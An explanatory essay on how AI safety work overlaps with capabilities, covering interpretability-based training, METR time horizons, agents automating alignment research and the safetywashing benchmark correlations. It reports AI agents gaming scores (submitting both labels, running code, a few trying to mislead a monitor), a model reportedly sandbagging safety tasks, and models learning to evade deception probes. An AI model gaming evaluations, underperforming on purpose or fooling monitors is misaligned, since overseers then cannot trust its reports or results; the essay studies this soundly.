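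The best-known objection is about safety. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them in ways the probe misses. Some safety researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", and *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion, applies the warning to Goodfire. A critic in the comments under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* objects in particular to Goodfire selling such methods to frontier companies, arguing that interpretability should remain an independent test of whether a model is aligned.

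Goodfire agrees that simple versions of the method fail in this way. In its hallucination work, the probes that gave rewards read a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not alter. The probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing. It concedes that the tests may not be fully independent, because its most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that evades one might evade the others.

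The post that drew the critic's comment defends the research by arguing that safety researchers at several organisations already do it, and that nobody can know whether it is safe for frontier models without studying it. This is a good argument for experiments on small models, but a weaker one for selling the results to frontier companies, which could gain the capabilities before anyone knows whether the probes still work on a deceptive model.

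### Drawing out a model's best performance

If a model fails to break into a test computer, it may lack the skill, or the safety tester may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Criminals who get hold of the model after its release will try many prompts and tools, so a tester who gives up early will underestimate the danger. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's best performance, a practice they call elicitation.

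Safety testers try to get the best performance they can out of a model, and developers want the same for their customers. A better way to prompt a model or connect it to tools makes the model more useful without further training, and it works equally well for a cyberattack and for an ordinary software project.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests a model. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working step by step. It fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Staff check suspicious successes for cheating.

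The scaffolds METR uses include Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI sell as coding products, so here METR is borrowing elicitation methods that developers had already built for commercial reasons. Other parts of its testing have less commercial value. Before GPT-5's release, for example, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

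### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's best-known measurement. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes rather than how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as:

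P(success) = σ(β log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As before, σ turns a number into a probability. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.7, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about one hour.

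The 50% horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra pointed out that METR had so few tasks of that last length that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

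The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

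METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, and a computer can check the results of most of them. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

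People use the time horizons for different purposes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called them the best available benchmark for predicting very capable AI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) found that optimists cite the time-horizon chart as evidence that human-level AI is close, safety advocates cite it as a warning, and chief executives are changing their companies' strategies because of what it might mean for jobs.

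### When a test becomes a target

Once a test is public, developers can train a model directly on its tasks, which raises the score without necessarily making the model better at anything else. They can also write thousands of similar tasks and train on those, or use the score to choose between two versions of a model. In these last two cases, the test may help developers build a better model.

Safety researchers have themselves turned benchmark test problems into training data. For their work on process supervision, Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems in the MATH benchmark into their training data and tested on the remaining 500.

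METR's tasks would make good training material, because a program can score most of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* calls tasks with checkable answers "natural targets for reinforcement learning" and warns that progress may have been slower on other tasks. METR reduces the risk of models being trained on its tasks by keeping about 85% of them private. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the public tasks from the analysis barely changed most models' 50% horizons, but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40% because the model had scored highly on RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning research tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and not the result of cheating, but the model could still have been trained on similar tasks.

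Developers can copy the idea of measuring time horizons even when the test tasks are private. OpenAI and Google now measure time horizons on their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal figure is probably the more useful target for a developer because it measures the work the company wants to automate.

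Detailed safety assessments may also contain information that would help rivals build stronger models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," though companies also have other reasons to keep such information private.

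### Would developers build the tests anyway?

Defenders of safety testing can reply that developers need to measure their models to sell them, and would do so without METR. OpenAI and Google's internal time-horizon measurements support this, although both companies may have taken the idea from METR. If developers would soon have built equally good tests themselves, outside testers add little to capabilities.

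Outsiders learn more from independent evaluations than developers do. A company's internal figures come from its own tasks, so outsiders cannot use them to compare companies, and the company can choose not to publish them. A government that wants to require precautions above some level of ability needs a test for that level and someone other than the developer to run it. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

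This reply is convincing for independent scores based on private tasks. It is less convincing for a public set of tasks released with a scoring program, because developers can train on it directly and governments rarely need it to be public. Tests of weak areas are harder to assess, because a public finding that models lack judgement helps people decide what to trust them with but also shows developers what to work on next.

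### An idea compared with a score

Olsson and colleagues could not easily have predicted that their work would lead to H3. An interpretability finding helps capabilities only if someone else sees a use for it, and most findings may never have such a use. But the finding is all the research produces, so researchers cannot publish it for other safety researchers without also giving it to model designers. This is one reason some safety researchers question whether to publish interpretability work at all.

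Safety tests help developers more predictably than interpretability research does. Developers can use a test to check whether a change worked, and reuse it on every new model without learning anything new about how models work. Testers can limit this help more than interpretability researchers can, because they can publish a score and withhold the tasks. But developers can still infer from a popular score what kind of tasks to write for themselves.

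Goodfire's approach combines interpretability with training. In its essay, Goodfire welcomes that this gives the field something to measure and improve: how well interpretability tools produce the intended change in a model. That would make it easier to tell which tools work. It would also give developers a commercial reason to fund the tools that are best at changing models, whether or not those are the best for checking models.

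## Does automating safety research also automate AI development?

People did the research on human feedback, induction heads and time horizons, but several AI companies now plan to hand much of their safety research to AI systems. A system that can do safety research can probably do a lot of capabilities research too, which makes the two kinds of research harder to separate.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a typical plan for automating safety research. A company starts with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own. It checks that they are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The agents then help people study the next, more capable model and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which helps to study its successor.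 People hand over more of the research with each generation. The plan depends on each model being only a little more capable than the one that helped to check it.

Agents need much the same skills for safety and capabilities research. Whether the aim is to make a model more honest or better at maths, a researcher reads earlier papers, proposes a method, writes training code, runs it and interprets the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says that to automate AI development, AI needs software engineering skills and the "research taste" to choose experiments worth running. Its evidence that AI is gaining research taste includes an experiment in which Claude agents outperformed two people on an open problem in AI safety.

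### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran that experiment at Anthropic earlier in 2026. The problem was how people could train models that know more than they do. Researchers study it by having a small, weak model label examples and training a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

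PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student model had 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

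The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test data, and some cheated. To find the correct label for an uncertain example, agents submitted both possible answers and saw which scored higher. On a coding version of the problem, they ran the code instead of learning from the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

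The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding problems, while another method worked on maths but failed on coding. The researchers then tried one of the higher-scoring methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they applied the method badly, but the result is a reason not to treat success on small models as progress on large ones.

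### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's larger study gave agents a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each failure, four other agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then repeated the following loop:

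1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, picks a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a chip used in AI data centres.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and adds the result to the leaderboard.

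The agents continued for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Three to five safety benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, so a method that closed most of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero overall.

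| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
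| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised, so the benchmarks, which people had chosen, mattered a lot.

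### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods. Each had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents overtook the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150.

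The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller lead.

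Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction. But in the weak-to-strong experiment, agents that started with different research directions had done much better than agents without any. Newer agents may need less guidance, or they may have had a better-developed literature to borrow from on the ten failures. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, which suggests that the literature helped a lot.

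### What the agents' methods cost

The agents' methods had to pass a check on maths, general knowledge and following instructions. The check rejected a method only if the model had clearly become worse, and it could miss a drop of 11 points or more. Knowledge and maths scores mostly held up, although the model trained against reward hacking lost 10 points in maths. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it's probably not chance that all ten models got worse. The agents' methods therefore seem to carry an alignment tax, and on these tests they look like safety research with little benefit to capabilities.

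But the loop that produced them could be used for capabilities research with few changes. Anthropic has published the code for others to build on, so a developer could keep the same agents, put maths and coding benchmarks on the leaderboard, and use the safety benchmarks as the check. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and half an hour of training may do more to change a model's behaviour than to give it new abilities. Still, the agents' safety purpose came mainly from their instructions and the scores they were trying to raise.

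In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly for the audit score, and the audit covered only those ten failures, so its version may differ more from the released model in other respects. Alignment training is a normal step in making a commercial model, so an agent that can do it automates part of both AI development and safety research.

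Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, though a few tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods reported in the study came from this cheating. The researchers warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection might succeed. They did not test whether the safety gains would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they say their results may not apply to research without benchmarks.

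### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led.

Leading research demands more than writing code for it. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI can also lead a lot of work without speeding it up by the same amount. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

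Anthropic earlier used a survey about model use to measure AI's role in its research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the small sample and the framing of the questions. Having models rate the work avoids some problems with surveys, but the models may overrate Claude's contribution. The 26% figure also covers all research and development, so it cannot show whether AI is taking over safety research faster than capabilities research.

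### Scores, experiments and arguments

How easily AI can take over a research task depends partly on how easily someone can check the result. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research into three kinds on this basis. In "number go up" research, a score measures success, such as a model's error in predicting text. In "normal science", researchers have to interpret results, but can test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in much of philosophy.

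Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how it can be checked, not on how much deep thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation.

Safety research includes all three kinds. Chen and colleagues' agents were trying to raise measurable scores. Studying why a model misbehaves is closer to normal science, and Carlsmith thinks AI could automate this about as readily as biology or parts of capabilities research. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or judging a safety plan that nobody can test yet. But he expects automated experiments to help with this too, for example by showing which methods of checking AI's arguments lead people to the right answer.

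Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the checking problem, because they want AI to design products and plan business strategies, work that is also hard to check. Carlsmith therefore considers methods for supervising difficult work central to both capabilities and safety research. If these methods succeed, they could make automated safety research more trustworthy and commercial AI more capable.

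Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because safety researchers usually cannot observe what they care about most. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it and try again, but safety researchers cannot give a possibly dangerous model real power to see whether it abuses that power. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

Combining this evidence is also difficult. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of three tests. It will pass all three 0.1% of the time if the tests' errors are independent, but could do so 10% of the time if the tests share a blind spot. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they may make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals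 to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Training agents to win human approval makes this worse, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.

### A benchmark for safety research

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies are improving AI's ability to do capabilities research by measuring it and training on it, and that safety researchers should do the same for safety research. The post suggests one large benchmark with tasks such as making models resist jailbreaks and auditing games, in which an auditor looks for something researchers have hidden in a model. Smaller benchmarks already cover parts of this work, including AuditBench for auditing.

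Such a benchmark would help researchers decide which tasks to give to which models. It could also reveal sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. So a model that is good at capabilities research won't necessarily do good safety research, even when the two require the same abilities.

According to the post, better safety researchers could also speed up capabilities research, but the effect would probably be small because companies already spend so much on capabilities. This is plausible, but the same reasoning limits the benefit to safety. If a benchmark mostly tests coding and running experiments, companies would have improved those skills anyway, so safety research would gain little from it. A benchmark would add more if it focused on tasks that capabilities teams have little reason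 to train for.

### Could companies automate safety research first?

Auditing games are a good candidate for such tasks because researchers know what they have hidden, so they can score the auditor, and because finding a hidden goal does not directly make a model better at maths or coding. However, a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that developed by accident during training. Looking for new threats and judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe to release resemble capabilities research even less, but they are also the hardest tasks to score.

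Many capabilities tasks, by contrast, have an obvious score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Errors in capabilities research also do less harm. If a training run fails, the company can try again, while a mistaken judgement that a model is safe could cause a disaster before anyone notices the error. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, but have to rely on human judgement for alignment. Carlsmith replied that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

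The best counterargument is that, as Carlsmith points out, safety experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. If agents make research labour cheap, compute will limit progress more, and safety researchers could run many more experiments while capabilities researchers wait for chips. Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs fit this argument. But the team expects some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make the experiments slower and more expensive, and worries that alignment research will then progress more slowly than capabilities research.

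Companies could automate some safety research early, especially work with good benchmarks and cheap experiments. Agents that can do this work will probably also be able to do capabilities research. A company that wants safety research to come first would have to assign its agents and chips to it, even when the same agents could be building a more capable model. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for international efforts to make it possible to pace automated AI development. A limit on which models may do AI research would also affect safety research.

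## Can the overlap be measured?

Arguments about whether RLHF, interpretability or automated research helps safety more than capabilities mostly rely on intuition. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to measure the overlap. It tested whether the models that do best on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones. If so, a company could raise its safety scores just by training a larger model, and easily pass this off as safety progress.

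### How the safetywashing study worked

The researchers compared 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have had pretraining but no further training as assistants. For each group, they did the following:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as school maths, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
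2. They computed the table's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the columns that best separates the models. A benchmark gets more weight if its results rise and fall with those of the others. Each model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
3. They ran the models on a safety benchmark, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

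The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' benchmark results and 78.3% in the base models', so one number summarises most of the differences between models. Among chat models, this number ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. When there are no ties, the formula is:

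ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five invented models, where 5 is the most capable or the safest:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on safety benchmark X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank on safety benchmark Y | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

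On benchmark X, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The more capable models are nearly always the safer ones, so a model's capabilities roughly predict its safety score. On benchmark Y, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. The more capable models tend to be a little less safe, but with only five models, a correlation this weak could easily be chance.

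Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%. They count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, correlate at 81.5%.

They also correlated the safety scores with training compute. They estimated compute for 21 of the chat models, mostly with the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Among base models, compute and the capabilities score correlated at 96.5%, so comparing safety scores with either one usually gives similar results.

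### Results by area

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. The table gives the main results for chat models. It compares the two calibration measures with accuracy on MMLU, the test of broad knowledge.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench (conversations graded by AI) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
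| Preference alignment | Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Supervising advanced AI | QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text adventure games) | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
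| Bias | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% | – |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% | – |
| Robustness | ANLI (questions chosen to fool older models) | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Misuse | WMDP, biological weapons knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |
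| Misuse | WMDP, cyberattack knowledge | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Scores on the preference benchmarks rise with capabilities because people prefer competent answers. On the ethics benchmarks, more capable models were better at recognising moral norms, but they behaved worse in the adventure games and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capabilities while scores on tests of behaviour tend not to, but they warn against assuming this for a benchmark that nobody has checked.

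The large negative correlations for misuse are the least surprising, because the WMDP benchmark tests knowledge useful for building weapons, and a model gets a lower safety score for answering correctly. A model with more general knowledge will usually have more of this knowledge too.

The calibration results show how much can depend on the choice of formula. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term, which here equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so the first model scores 0 + 0.24 and the second 0 + 0.09. Since lower is better, the more accurate model appears better calibrated. RMS calibration error leaves out the second term, so both models score 0.

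Developers sometimes measure safety with scores that correlate strongly with capabilities. BBQ's ambiguous questions do not contain enough information to answer, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Its "disambiguated" questions do contain the answer, which makes them closer to a reading test, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Google DeepMind still reported these scores as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

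### What a correlation can't show

A correlation across models does not show what any one research project caused. A project can improve a benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities without making the model more capable on the usual measures. For example, human preference rises with capabilities across models, but when OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, contractors strongly preferred the new model even though it scored slightly worse on several standard tests.

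Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the same model before and after applying a safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep doing this. For example, early work on how well image classifiers handle corrupted images used scores that controlled for general ability, but later work increasingly used scores that did not. They argue that once a score that correlates with general ability becomes popular, people will raise it by using a stronger model.

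A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary by four of the study's authors, raised another problem. More capable models are usually newer, so their developers may also have put more safety work into them, which could explain some of the positive correlations. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for misuse could become positive without any change to the benchmark. The commenter added that people could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for newer models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that will persist as models improve.

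Even a stable high correlation has two possible explanations. The benchmark may mainly measure capability, despite being labeled a safety benchmark. This is probably true of GPQA, a difficult science exam that safety researchers adopted for experiments on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. Its correlation with capabilities is 77.7%. Or greater capability may improve that kind of safety, as when a model misreads fewer instructions because it understands language better. In the second case, a company that reports a higher score is right that its model has become safer in that respect, but wrong if it credits its safety research.

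In both cases, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* advises safety researchers to leave a problem to capabilities researchers if it shrinks as models become more capable, and to work on something else. This advice makes sense if the capability gains are coming anyway. But making models more capable does not necessarily reduce the total risk, because the same gains also increase knowledge useful for weapons.

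A low correlation is even easier to misread, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that little can be inferred about a benchmark's quality from a low correlation. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and called for closer links between what benchmarks measure and real-world harm, but a correlation with capabilities cannot establish such links.

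Many of the low figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the real threshold is probably higher. Both bias correlations in the table are weaker than 39%, and both change sign in the base models: CrowS-Pairs goes from 28.5% to −31.6%, and BBQ's ambiguous questions from −37.3% to 30.8%. The study gives much better evidence that ETHICS and QuALITY track capabilities than it does about the direction of the bias correlations.

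Another commenter pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a score rises. If every model scored between 70 and 71, the ranking could match capabilities perfectly, yet a company would have no meaningful gain to advertise. The slope, the number of safety points gained per unit of capability, matters more for judging whether there is such a gain.

The slope also gives a rough baseline for judging claims of differential progress. Suppose a safety score has risen by 4 points for each unit of the capabilities score, and a new model gains 2 units and 10 safety points. The trend predicts 8 of those points, so other factors, including any new safety work, account for the remaining 2. But the older models had safety training too, so the trend estimates what would happen if developers carried on as before, not what would happen without safety research.

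### Newer models and newer benchmarks

Ren and colleagues studied open models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o already scored well above all of them on capabilities. A single capabilities score still works for newer models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance in frontier models' scores.

Safety is harder to reduce to one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for underlying traits in the 134 with complete results. One trait explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more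 harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests overall.

The broadest later test partly confirms the 2024 results. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). More capable models again did better on ethics benchmarks, but they did worse on benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies report, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The main patterns held among models released before October 2024 and among those released after.

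Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. How answers were graded, by an AI model or not, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than what the benchmarks were supposed to measure. This could explain some of the low correlations in *Safetywashing*, since AI judges grade the jailbreak tests while most capability benchmarks have fixed answers. It can't explain all of them, because an AI judge also grades MT-Bench, whose scores correlate strongly with capabilities.

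*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. When the researchers gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the scores correlated with MMLU at 71%. When they counted only how many safe records a model recognised, the correlation was 16%, though it had been 85% with their first nine models.

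In a test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation between capability and safety was −44% across 21 models but only −16% across 40, though the difference could be due to chance. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their capabilities were similar. The developers' training choices may explain this, but Wang and colleagues had only a few models from each company and could not show the cause.

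Some new benchmarks report their own correlations with capability, as Ren and colleagues had recommended. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and capability. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which the 2024 study had tested as a measure of alignment.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It puts a model under pressure to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement, then asks neutral questions about the same fact to find out what the model believes. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and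 −59.9% for honesty.

MASK comes closer than TruthfulQA to measuring honesty on its own, but some of the negative correlation may come from its scoring. The benchmark does not count a model as lying when the model has no consistent belief to contradict, so smaller models may look more honest partly because they know less.

The negative result for sycophancy may not have lasted. According to the 2024 summary, it could change as models improved, as it had for truthfulness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) studied 17 models and found that larger models resisted sycophancy better, while alignment training made sycophancy worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024, though it compared models by release date, not capability.

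The overlap is still hard to study with most safety benchmarks for AI agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 24 of 40 measure only safety. An agent that does nothing could do well on such a benchmark, and its score would not show how much usefulness it had given up to be safe.

### A checklist for a single project

Someone deciding whether to start or fund a project needs to know about that project, and these studies only compare models. The questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika published in 2022 is more useful here. Its section on capabilities asks, in substance:

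1. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
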